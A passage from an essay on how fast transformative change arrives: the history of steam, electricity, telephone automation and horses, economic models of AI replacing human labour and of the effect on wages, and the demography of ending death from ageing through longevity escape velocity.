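(The first and third figures in the last column average two twenty-year periods.)

Output per worker also grew slowly at first. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that it rose by only about 16% between 1770 and 1820. Total factor productivity growth didn't reach its nineteenth-century peak of 1.3% a year until 1856–73, about a century after the Industrial Revolution began.

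Because the output data are so fragile, Antràs and Voth (2000), in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*, estimated productivity growth from incomes instead. If an economy gets more from the same inputs, somebody must receive the extra income, so they added up the growth of wages, rents and returns on capital, weighting each by its share of income. They too found productivity growth close to zero between 1770 and 1800, and faster growth after that. The economic historian Peter Temin had objected that Britain exported most kinds of manufactured goods, which seems odd if only cotton, iron and a few other industries were improving. Crafts and Harley replied that a more flexible model of trade could explain those exports.

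Steam power spread too slowly at first to add much to British output. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) reports an estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without it. British steam engines supplied about 35,000 horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and 1.7 million in 1870. Water power long remained cheaper for most users. Steam added less than a hundredth of a percentage point a year to growth in output per worker before 1830, and about a quarter of a point a year over the next thirty years, when companies were building railways.

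### Rebuilding the factory

Electricity's delay was shorter but still long. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. At first, many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the old shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change to separate motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Separate motors saved energy, but the larger gain was that factories could produce more with the same workers and equipment. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft.

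In 1990 the economist Paul David used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of his paper, says that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to pass 50%. The main gains in productivity came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. Productivity grew faster in that decade than in the one before in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of American manufacturing industries.

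It is harder to say how much of that surge came from electricity. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that the original census returns from individual factories no longer exist, so it uses reports on North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926. But the timing fits David's explanation. If AI followed the same course, employers might spend decades fitting it into existing jobs and then reorganise most industries within about ten years, a change that people living through it could reasonably call abrupt.

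### From one country to the next

New technologies have usually taken decades to spread between countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) puts the average at 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Adoption times varied widely between technologies and countries, and Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention.

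Adoption in this sense means only that a technology has arrived in a country. Economists measure separately how intensively each country uses it, and developing economies have on average used new technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies.

Because of these delays, two transitions that began together could reach other countries at different times. If a treatment that stops ageing and machines able to do all paid work appeared in one country in the same year, other countries would typically wait about four decades for each, based on the historical average, but one could spread faster than the other.

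### Farm workers and telephone operators

The decline of farm work is the largest replacement of human work so far, and one of the slowest. About three quarters of American workers farmed in 1800. According to the US Department of Agriculture, 41% still did in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. Even when the decline was fastest, the share fell by less than one percentage point a year. At that speed, many families could leave farming when the children chose other work, without a parent losing a job.

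Machines caused only part of the decline in farm employment. In Britain, much of the movement of workers from farming to industry had happened by 1759, before the Industrial Revolution. As farmers everywhere produced more and incomes grew, people spent only part of the extra money on food, so other industries grew and needed workers. Farm employment could therefore almost disappear without total employment shrinking, but only because people could do other work better or more cheaply than machines.

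Telephone exchanges in the United States took decades to automate. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard, and the job was one of the most common for young American women. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891. But AT&T, which dominated American telephony, began replacing its operators on a large scale only around 1920, and did not close its last manual exchange until 1978.

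Within each city, however, the change happened almost at once, because engineers switched a whole exchange to the new equipment at the same time. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) used the different dates on which cities switched to measure the effect on operators. The number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% soon after the change. Ten years later, former operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work. Women who reached working age after the change were about as likely to have a job as those before them, because clerical and service jobs grew enough to replace the lost operator jobs.

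In a companion paper on AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that the national pace was slow because the operators' work affected billing, equipment, telephone numbers and customer service, and the company had to change all of these together. Factory owners had the same difficulty with shafts and belts. The slow pace also meant that an operator could have got very little warning from national employment figures. The census counted more telephone operators in 1950 than in 1920 because Americans were making so many more calls, even though thousands of women had lost the job in between.

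### Horses

Unlike farm workers, horses had no other industry to move into. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, a fall of nearly 90%. In England, the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007).

The number of horses in England kept growing for seventy years after the first modern intercity railway opened in 1830. Railways took over long-distance transport, but horses still had to haul goods and passengers to and from the stations. Engines could do these short journeys only once they were small enough for cars, lorries and tractors. An observer in 1900 could therefore have argued from decades of evidence that engines created work for horses. People now make a similar argument when they point out that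 employment has risen for two centuries as machines improved. It could fail for the same reason, if machines become able to do the work that still requires people.

Clark argues that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it became too low to pay for their feed. This resembles the demanding version of post-labour, in which a robot costs less than a human worker's food. Horses are a reasonable model for how demand for a kind of labour can collapse, but a poor one for what would happen to the labourers. Breeders produced fewer horses when they could no longer sell them, and owners sent many to slaughter, whereas the number of people doesn't depend on employers' demand for them. People can also own the machines that replace them, vote for pensions and taxes, and learn new occupations, although retraining wouldn't help once machines could do every job more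 cheaply.

### Whether AI will spread faster

In most of these cases, an invention arrived years or decades before its main effects. The delay was longest when using the invention properly meant reorganising everything around it. Once the change reached a particular factory or city, it could be very quick. Garfinkel (2023) similarly concludes in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that such transformations have typically been very gradual and staggered, though he thinks AI could prove more revolutionary than its predecessors. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) also expects AI's full economic effect to take time, because it will depend partly on how firms and economies reorganise.

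AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it is software. Grace (2015) notes that nobody has to build a factory to deploy a new algorithm. A developer can send an improved program to every customer the same day, whereas each mill needed its own steam engine. The delay between a technology's arrival and its productivity gains was already getting shorter before the recent wave of AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) finds that steam, electricity and information technology all raised productivity late, but that the delay was substantial only for steam and electricity.

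AI may also be able to do some of the reorganising. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system can write the code that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. If it did this well, it would shorten the stage that held up electricity and automatic telephone exchanges. It would help less where the delay is physical, as with building robots or power stations, or where a law requires a person to do the work.

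People started using generative AI unusually quickly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached about 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market model, and the internet about 30% three years after it opened to commercial traffic. The comparison somewhat favours AI, because a personal computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone could try a chatbot free. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users.

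Far fewer people used AI for a large part of their work. In the same survey, workers used generative AI for only 5.7% of all working hours. A US Census Bureau survey in the summer of 2025 found that just under 10% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, up from 3.7% two years earlier, but a firm counted as a user even if AI did very little of its work.

Chatbots reached most countries within months, whereas earlier technologies took more than forty years on average, but a large gap in use remains between richer and poorer countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 16.3% of the world's people had used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025. The share was 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries and 14.1% in poorer ones. Faster arrival is now well established. Showing that AI can also shorten the slower stage, in which firms reorganise around a technology, would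 require its share of working hours to rise much faster than electricity's share of factory power, which took about two decades to go from under 5% to half.

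## How human labour could stop being needed

Once an AI system can do a task, an employer still has to fit it into a job and reorganise the rest of the work around it before the worker is no longer needed. Somebody also has to build the computers that run it, and robots if the task is physical, and investors have to pay for both. Economists have modelled each of these steps, and their forecasts for the next few decades range from a barely noticeable gain in output to explosive growth.

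### Why the last tasks matter most

Most of these models divide production into tasks that people or machines can do. A restaurant needs cooking, cleaning and accounts, and machines take over each task when they can do it more cheaply. The effect on output depends on how well more of one task makes up for less of another, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution, as Nordhaus did for computers and labour. When the elasticity is below 1, tasks complement each other. For example, a restaurant that does no cooking serves no meals, however much accounting it does. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the scarce tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

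The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity is 1/2 and every task matters equally. Output, Y, is then given by

1/Y = the average of 1/yᵢ over all tasks

where yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do. Start with every yᵢ equal to 1, so that output is also 1. Now suppose machines do half the tasks almost free, in enormous quantities, while the same number of people keep working on each of the other tasks. For the machines' tasks, 1/yᵢ shrinks to nearly zero, so the average falls to 1/2 and output doubles. If machines do 90% of the tasks, output rises 10-fold, and if they do 99%, it rises 100-fold. The last nine percentage points multiply output by as much as the first ninety did.

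Steady automation can therefore end in very rapid growth. If machines take over one percentage point of tasks each year, starting from none, output grows by 1% in the first year, 2% in the 51st, 11% in the 91st and 100% in the 99th. This still counts as gradual on Christiano's test, because output doubles over the four years from the end of year 92 to the end of year 96, before it first doubles in a single year.

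In the example, displaced workers stay idle. If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, output would rise 4-fold, 100-fold and 10,000-fold at the same three stages. Moving people to the tasks that limit output can matter as much as automating all the others.

A lower elasticity makes the gains much smaller. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value, and they value the thinking work that people now do on computers at a third of the economy. If AI did all of that work in unlimited quantities, output would rise by less than a fifth. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and an unlimited supply of it would add only about 2% to output even at an elasticity of 1/2. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

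### Slow and fast forecasts from one model

To estimate how fast the weak links might disappear, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge which ones machines did each year. They estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in private business as a whole in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs.

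Most of the benefit came from moving machines into new tasks. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements of how fast automation went. If the true speed was half that, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

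Jones and Tonetti then ran two versions of the model forward. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060.

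The explosion in growth requires machines to take over every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In the slow version, economies with and without these permanently human tasks look the same for 75 years. Growth statistics would therefore be of almost no help in predicting whether human labour could eventually become unnecessary.

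The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was much smaller. According to Jones and Tonetti, he found that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by less than 1% on Acemoglu's estimate and by about 7% on theirs. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low estimates consider only recent AI models, such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a reasonable guide to what a limited technology might add, but not to when people will stop being needed.

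Some critics think that even the faster of Jones and Tonetti's forecasts is too slow. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of their paper that it discusses, because it predicts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. But people who accept the weak-link arithmetic can still expect explosive growth soon if they think machines will automate the last tasks within a decade or two.

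### From tasks to jobs

A job lasts until machines can do all of its core tasks. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) use this to calculate the share of jobs that still need a person. Suppose each job has ten core tasks, drawn independently from all the tasks in the economy. When machines can do 90% of tasks, the chance that they can do all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about 65% of jobs still need a person. When machines can do 99% of tasks, that share falls to about 10%. Employment could therefore hold up for decades of automation and then fall quickly.

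Employers can reduce their need for workers faster by regrouping the tasks that make up each job. If machines do half of what each of ten clerks used to do, a manager can give the remaining work to five of them. But someone has to redesign the jobs, retrain the five and decide who is responsible when the machines make mistakes.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this kind of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society, even though they think AI's abilities will keep improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery without speeding up clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients and five of those are spent in trials, making all the other work instantaneous would only halve the wait.

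They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. An employer who has to check all of a machine's work still needs someone who can judge it.

Two of the three had already argued at greater length for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That suggestion might explain the essay's readership, but it doesn't answer the argument about organisations.

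A better objection is that new companies don't have to reorganise. If a start-up can do with machines what an established firm does with a thousand people, the established firm can lose its customers before it adapts. This objection is strongest in industries that are easy to enter, such as software. But a new drug company has to run the same trials as an old one, and a new law firm depends on the same courts. Kapoor and his co-authors don't treat such barriers as permanent, and want researchers to study how regulators could speed up drug testing. Their argument therefore supports a delay, but how long it lasts depends partly on politics.

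### Computers and robots

Even if AI could do every job, there might not be enough computers to run it everywhere. The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, separates having AGI from having enough computing power to use it. He defines AGI as people knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in a published response titled *Discussion*, likewise describe his predictions as applying to a world with both AGI and abundant computing resources.

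Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers can together perform about 10^21. If those estimates are right, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching the brains of eight billion people would take another 16 to 23 years if computing power doubled every year.

This calculation is very rough, because the estimate of the world's computing power dates from 2023 and a machine doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a job. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that a computer can do a sum in one operation, while a person may use brain activity equivalent to billions of operations. They add that the reverse is often true of physical tasks. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a lot of computation.

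Physical work also needs robots, which factories have to build from metal, motors and chips. If a stock of one million capable robots doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to reach a billion. Under the weak-link arithmetic, this delay matters because only about a third of the economy is thinking work done on computers. Even with unlimited office work, people would still have to wait for nurses and electricians.

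Robots have long done some physical work, mostly in places that engineers designed around them. In American car plants, they do much of the welding and painting. Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1987 and the early 2020s, machines in the car industry improved at their tasks at least 5.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. If robots improve at the car industry's pace and AI software at the computer industry's, physical tasks will probably be among the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to need people for several decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

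*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, models computing, automation and investment together. In the model, investors pay for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets machines do a larger share of tasks and do each one more productively. Output rises, and investors put some of the gain into more chips and research. Users can choose how well tasks substitute for each other, how much it costs to expand production quickly and whether a resource such as land stays fixed.

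The results depend on those choices, so GATE is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date. Depending on the setting, displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out shortages of training data, the differences between manual and mental tasks, and productivity gains unrelated to AI. In the basic version, a single planner invests for everyone with perfect foresight. Real investors don't know when AI will be able to do a task, and Epoch AI expects that uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation.

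### When machines can pay for more machines

Automation could slow itself down by reducing wages, because workers' savings fund some of the new machines. Edhan and Hellman examine when automation could continue without those savings. They distinguish ordinary capital from "artificial labour", meaning AI systems and robots that do work as people do but that investors can own and multiply. They define "automation breakaway" as the point where savings from the income earned by ordinary capital and artificial labour are enough to maintain both and keep automating new tasks.

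Suppose an economy's annual output is worth 100. Owners of ordinary capital receive 35, owners of artificial labour receive 15 and workers receive 50. Owners save 40% of their income and workers save 10%. Maintaining the machines and automating the next tasks costs 22. The owners save only 20, so they need some of the 5 that workers save. A few years later, owners of artificial labour receive 25 and workers receive 40. Owners now save 24, which covers the cost without workers' savings, so the economy has reached breakaway.

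In this example, workers still earn 40% of all income, production would stop without them, and total output hasn't risen. The change came entirely from moving income towards people who save more of it and whose savings count as machine finance in the model. Edhan and Hellman show that a shift in income towards artificial labour can be enough even when the next round of automation reduces output.

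Breakaway can also end, because it lasts only while each further step in automation adds at least as much to savings from machine income as to the required investment. In Edhan and Hellman's basic version, the cost of automating another 1% of tasks rises as fewer tasks remain. It is five times as high when machines do 90% of tasks as when they do 50%, and fifty times as high at 99%. An economy could therefore finance most of the transition from machine income but struggle to finance automating the last tasks, unless it slowed the pace of automation.

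Their paper gives a condition for breakaway but doesn't estimate how close any country is to meeting it. Savings alone also wouldn't guarantee that investors kept building, because they would need customers. O'Neill and colleagues argue that if AI caused mass unemployment, governments would have to redistribute income, partly to sustain demand for what the machines produce.

### Wages before and after full automation

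In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how fast tasks are automated compared with how fast machines accumulate. The table shows a simple case with an elasticity of 1/2 and machines that are exactly as productive as people at any task the machines can do. The wage is 1 when machines can't do any tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage if machines have 3 times the capacity of all workers | Wage if machines have 9 times the capacity of all workers |
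|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machine work makes the tasks left to people more valuable. If machines have three times the capacity of people, people supply a quarter of the total. Once fewer than a quarter of tasks require people, some have to compete directly with machines, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. Having more machines delays this fall. When machines can do 75% of tasks, tripling their number quadruples the wage. After full automation, building more machines no longer raises the wage.

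Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five. In both cases, growth was about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapsed as the economy approached full automation. In another simulation, a burst of automation left a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapsed, then recovered once investors had built enough machines to make human labour scarce again. A sudden fall in wages would therefore be poor evidence that human labour was no longer needed.

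Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much in total after AGI as before it, because they could in principle produce things in the old way. But his baseline is an economy with no computing power, like the first row of the table. Today's workers already benefit from machines and are further down the table, so they could lose a great deal without contradicting his result. The result fails if people and machines compete for something in fixed supply, such as land.

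Labour's share of income falls towards zero in Restrepo's model, even though wages stay positive. An employer won't pay someone more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Wages therefore stop rising with output, while total computing power and its owners' income keep growing.

How abrupt this would feel to workers depends on whether computing power or software arrives last. If AI can already do the work but computers are scarce, employers automate each task only when they can afford the computing power, so wages in each occupation change smoothly. If computers are plentiful but the software is missing, employers automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. Wages can then jump up or down, and they always fall when machines learn an occupation's last task.

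A few people might still earn high pay late in the transition. Edhan and Hellman find that as the number of jobs that need a person approaches zero, average pay in those jobs can keep rising while the total paid to workers disappears. High pay for electricians, for example, could be a sign that most other work had become easy to replace.

American data fit the early part of this path, when machines take over tasks without making labour plentiful. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines went from doing 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 to 72% in 2000, yet capital's share of income fell from 35% to 33%. The things machines did became so cheap that people didn't spend a larger share of their money on them. By 2023 machines did 81% of tasks and capital's share had risen to 42%, leaving workers with 58%.

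That is a large fall in 23 years, though it could have other causes, such as less competition between firms. It also came too early for generative AI to explain much of it, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022. The half-century before 2000 shows that labour's share of income can stay steady while machines take over most of the tasks, so a falling share is a late sign that human work is no longer needed.

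### Paid work that nobody needs

People could still be paid to work after production stopped needing them. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

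A waiter in that economy could have a secure job, but their pay could not keep rising. If waiters charged more than the cost of the computing power and energy needed to replace them, restaurants would use machines.

A law can remove the ceiling that the price of computing sets on wages. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society keeps for people even though machines could do it, such as judging or being a priest. If the law bars machines from sentencing defendants, courts have to hire human judges, whatever computing costs. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages rising after full automation became technically possible.

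Customers' tastes could have the same effect, although Restrepo doubts that they would in many occupations. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI system gave better treatment, or deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. His argument is persuasive when people are paying for a result, but it doesn't apply when they are paying for the person. Spectators still follow human chess champions decades after computers overtook them, and a rich family might employ a human butler because few others could afford one.

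Counting jobs or wages can't show whether an economy is post-labour. A more direct test is what would happen if people stopped working. Restrepo thinks that today's economy would collapse if half of them stopped, but that in a world with AGI and abundant computing power they "would not be missed". Even in that world, a strike by judges would close the courts until the legislature let machines hear cases.

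## How death from ageing could end

Curing one fatal disease leaves a patient to die of another, much as an economy that automates one task still depends on people to do the rest. The main fatal diseases of rich countries all become much more likely with age. Unless minds could be moved onto computers, ending death from ageing would require treatments for that shared increase in risk.

### A risk that doubles every eight years

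In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that over much of adult life the death rate rises by a constant percentage with each year of age. In people it doubles about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. Written as a formula, the mortality hazard at age x is

m(x) = α · e^(βx)

where α sets the overall level of risk and β sets how steeply it climbs. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits this curve to deaths among American men from 2010 to 2019 and gets 0.000058 for α and 0.085 for β, which means that risk doubles every 8.2 years. On that curve, a man's chance of dying within a year is about 0.17% at 40, 0.95% at 60 and 5.2% at 80.

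The law doesn't hold at every age. The risk of death is lowest at about age 10, and accidents raise it among teenagers and young adults. Death rates also seem to rise more slowly after about 80, although researchers disagree about how much of that slowing comes from errors in the records of very old people.

The steepness of the curve limits what ordinary medicine can achieve. The risk of death doubles about every eight years, so halving it at every age adds only about eight years to life. Preventing a quarter of all deaths adds a little over three. The epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky estimates in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that a cure for cancer would add about three years to life expectancy and a cure for heart disease about 4.5. He estimates that curing all fatal diseases would raise it only to about 90, because people's bodies would still wear out.

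### Why a constant risk means 1,400 years

Stopping the rise in risk would do far more than lowering it. In the main case of Bostrom's 2026 paper, where the risk stays at 0.07% a year, the chance of surviving another t years is e^(−0.0007t). That is 93% for a century and 3% for five thousand years. The average remaining life is the area under this survival curve from now to infinity:

∫ e^(−0.0007t) dt = 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,430 years

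The reasoning is the same as for a die. The chance of a six is one in six on every throw, so the average wait is six throws.

How long people would live without ageing depends on the risk of death that remains. If safer roads and better emergency care halved that risk, the average lifespan would double to about 2,900 years. If a treatment froze a 60-year-old man's annual risk of death at its present 0.95%, without making him younger, he could expect to live about 105 more years.

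### How fast medicine would have to improve

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argued that medicine could hold people's risk constant without ever completely curing ageing. People move up the Gompertz curve as they get older, while better medicine lowers the whole curve. If mortality at every age falls at a steady rate r, a person's own risk after t years is

today's risk × e^((β − r)t)

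A person's risk of death rises over time if r, the rate at which mortality at each age falls, is smaller than β, the rate at which risk grows with age. It stays constant if the two are equal and falls if r is larger. A risk that doubles every eight years grows by about 9% a year, so mortality at each age has to fall by between 8% and 9% a year to cancel the growth. De Grey rounds this to 10%.

No long-lived population has come close to ending death from ageing. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) measured mortality in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries between 1992 and 2019. The table shows how fast the chance of dying fell in the last decade of that period.

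| Age range | Men, fall per year in the 2010s | Women, fall per year in the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 55–74 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 75–84 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The best of these figures is less than a third of the required rate. At ages 75 to 84, progress would have to be about six times as fast.

By the same arithmetic, a 1.4% annual fall in mortality shifts the curve by about a sixth of a year, or 60 days, each year. Life expectancy at birth in these regions rose by an average of 65 days a year for men and 40 for women in the 2010s. Mortality would have to fall by about 4% a year to add half a year of life per year, which is half the rate needed for escape velocity.

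De Grey expected a large acceleration because he wanted to repair the damage that ageing causes, while most researchers were trying to slow ageing. Slowing ageing helps people less if they are already old. A drug that halved the speed at which a 60-year-old man's risk of death rises would give him about 33 more years on average, instead of 23. Repair could lower his risk straight away. It would also give researchers more time, because if a first treatment added 20 or 30 healthy years, they would have that long to develop a better one.

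Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an extract from de Grey's 2007 book, explains why the treatments would have to keep improving. Suppose that doctors can repair half the types of damage in a 60-year-old and make her biologically 40. By the time she is biologically 60 again, she is 80 by the calendar. She has 20 years of new repairable damage and 80 years of the damage that the treatment couldn't repair. Repeating the treatment might now make her only ten years younger biologically, and the next round even less. She can keep her biological age down only if doctors have meanwhile learned to repair some of the remaining types of damage.

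A mouse in the same position would almost certainly die, because tripling its last year of life would give researchers only two extra years to improve the treatment. They would have about 20 with a person. De Grey calculated that the treatments would at first have to halve the unrepairable damage about every 40 years, and could improve more slowly after that. This requirement applies only after someone has developed a first treatment that adds 20 or 30 years, though it sounds much easier to meet than a sixfold acceleration.

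He uses the history of flight to support the idea of steady improvement. Inventors failed for centuries, but after the Wright brothers succeeded, aircraft improved at a fairly even pace, with the first jet airliner after 46 years and Concorde after another 20. However, Concorde retired in 2003, and airlines went back to slower aircraft. Medicine could similarly lose escape velocity, although fast progress in one period can make up for slower progress later.

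### Born a few years too early

Even smooth medical progress could divide people sharply by year of birth. If mortality at every age began to fall just fast enough to keep each person's risk of death constant, someone who was 80 at the start would always face thirty times the risk of someone who was 40. If mortality fell by 10% a year, each person's risk would shrink by about 2% a year. The risks of all future years would then add up to a finite total, about 49 times the first year's risk, so some people would never die. The table shows both cases, calculated from the mortality curve for American men.

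| Age when faster progress begins | Average years left with no further progress | Average years left if own risk stays constant | Chance of never dying if mortality falls 10% a year for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 575 | 92% |
| 50 | 31 | 246 | 82% |
| 60 | 23 | 105 | 63% |
| 70 | 15 | 45 | 33% |
| 80 | 10 | 19 | 8% |

The last column is too optimistic because it is based on accidental deaths falling towards zero along with all others. If accidents and violence continued to carry a risk of 0.07% a year, people who reached escape velocity would live roughly another 1,400 years. But the gap between generations would remain. Today a 50-year-old can expect 31 more years and an 80-year-old 10, which is a small difference compared with the one at escape velocity.

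De Grey estimated that if mortality fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The older person would get each treatment only just in time and would spend many years frail and at high risk of dying, while the younger would never become that frail.

The rate of improvement could rise from 1.4% to 10% over several decades without a discontinuity or single breakthrough in medicine, and people born on either side of a fairly narrow range of years would still have very different lives. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, asks whether people now in middle age might be the last generation to die. They have roughly 40 years left on average, so the answer depends on whether improvement accelerates within that time.

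### A century of gains, then a slowdown

Life expectancy at birth in rich countries rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century. In 2002, the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. Many researchers expected the rise to continue, but Olshansky had predicted in 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85. In 2024, he and his colleagues checked that prediction against three decades of data.

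One study compared death rates and life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Hong Kong and the United States, and calculated what share of recent newborns would reach 100. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024) reports that life expectancy in the nine places other than the United States rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period. Gains were smaller in the most recent decade than in the 1990s. Gains fell below 0.2 years a year everywhere except Hong Kong and South Korea, where Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* suggests that large improvements came later.

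Across all ten populations, about 5% of girls and 1.8% of boys could expect to reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8% and 4.4%, and the United States had 3.1% and 1.3%. Olshansky and his colleagues thought it optimistic to expect more than 15% of women and 5% of men in most countries to reach 100 this century, unless someone develops treatments that slow ageing.

They also found that each extra year of life expectancy is harder to add. Raising men's from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in mortality at every age, close to what the Gompertz curve for American men implies. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut. This may be partly because the curve is steeper in populations with low mortality. In *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025) examined life tables for 251 countries and regions from 1980 to 2020. Where young adults are less likely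 to die, risk tends to climb faster with age, so the curves for different populations meet. In industrialised countries with good records, they meet at 95 to 100 years, as they did more than three decades ago. Medicine has therefore made death at 50 much less likely but has done little for people approaching 100. A steeper curve also makes escape velocity harder to reach, because mortality has to fall faster to cancel the rise with age.

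Life expectancy for a calendar year can mislead, because it combines that year's death rates at different ages instead of following people through life. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) follows people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the longest-lived countries, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six methods of forecasting the remaining deaths of people born between 1939 and 2000 all gave smaller gains, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year. No group born in those years reaches an average of 100 in any of the forecasts.

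Some of the methods were too pessimistic when the researchers used them to forecast how long people born between 1919 and 1938 would live. One method's forecasts were too low by an average of 2.4 years. That error is smaller than the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, but for that method it is up to 79% of the gap.

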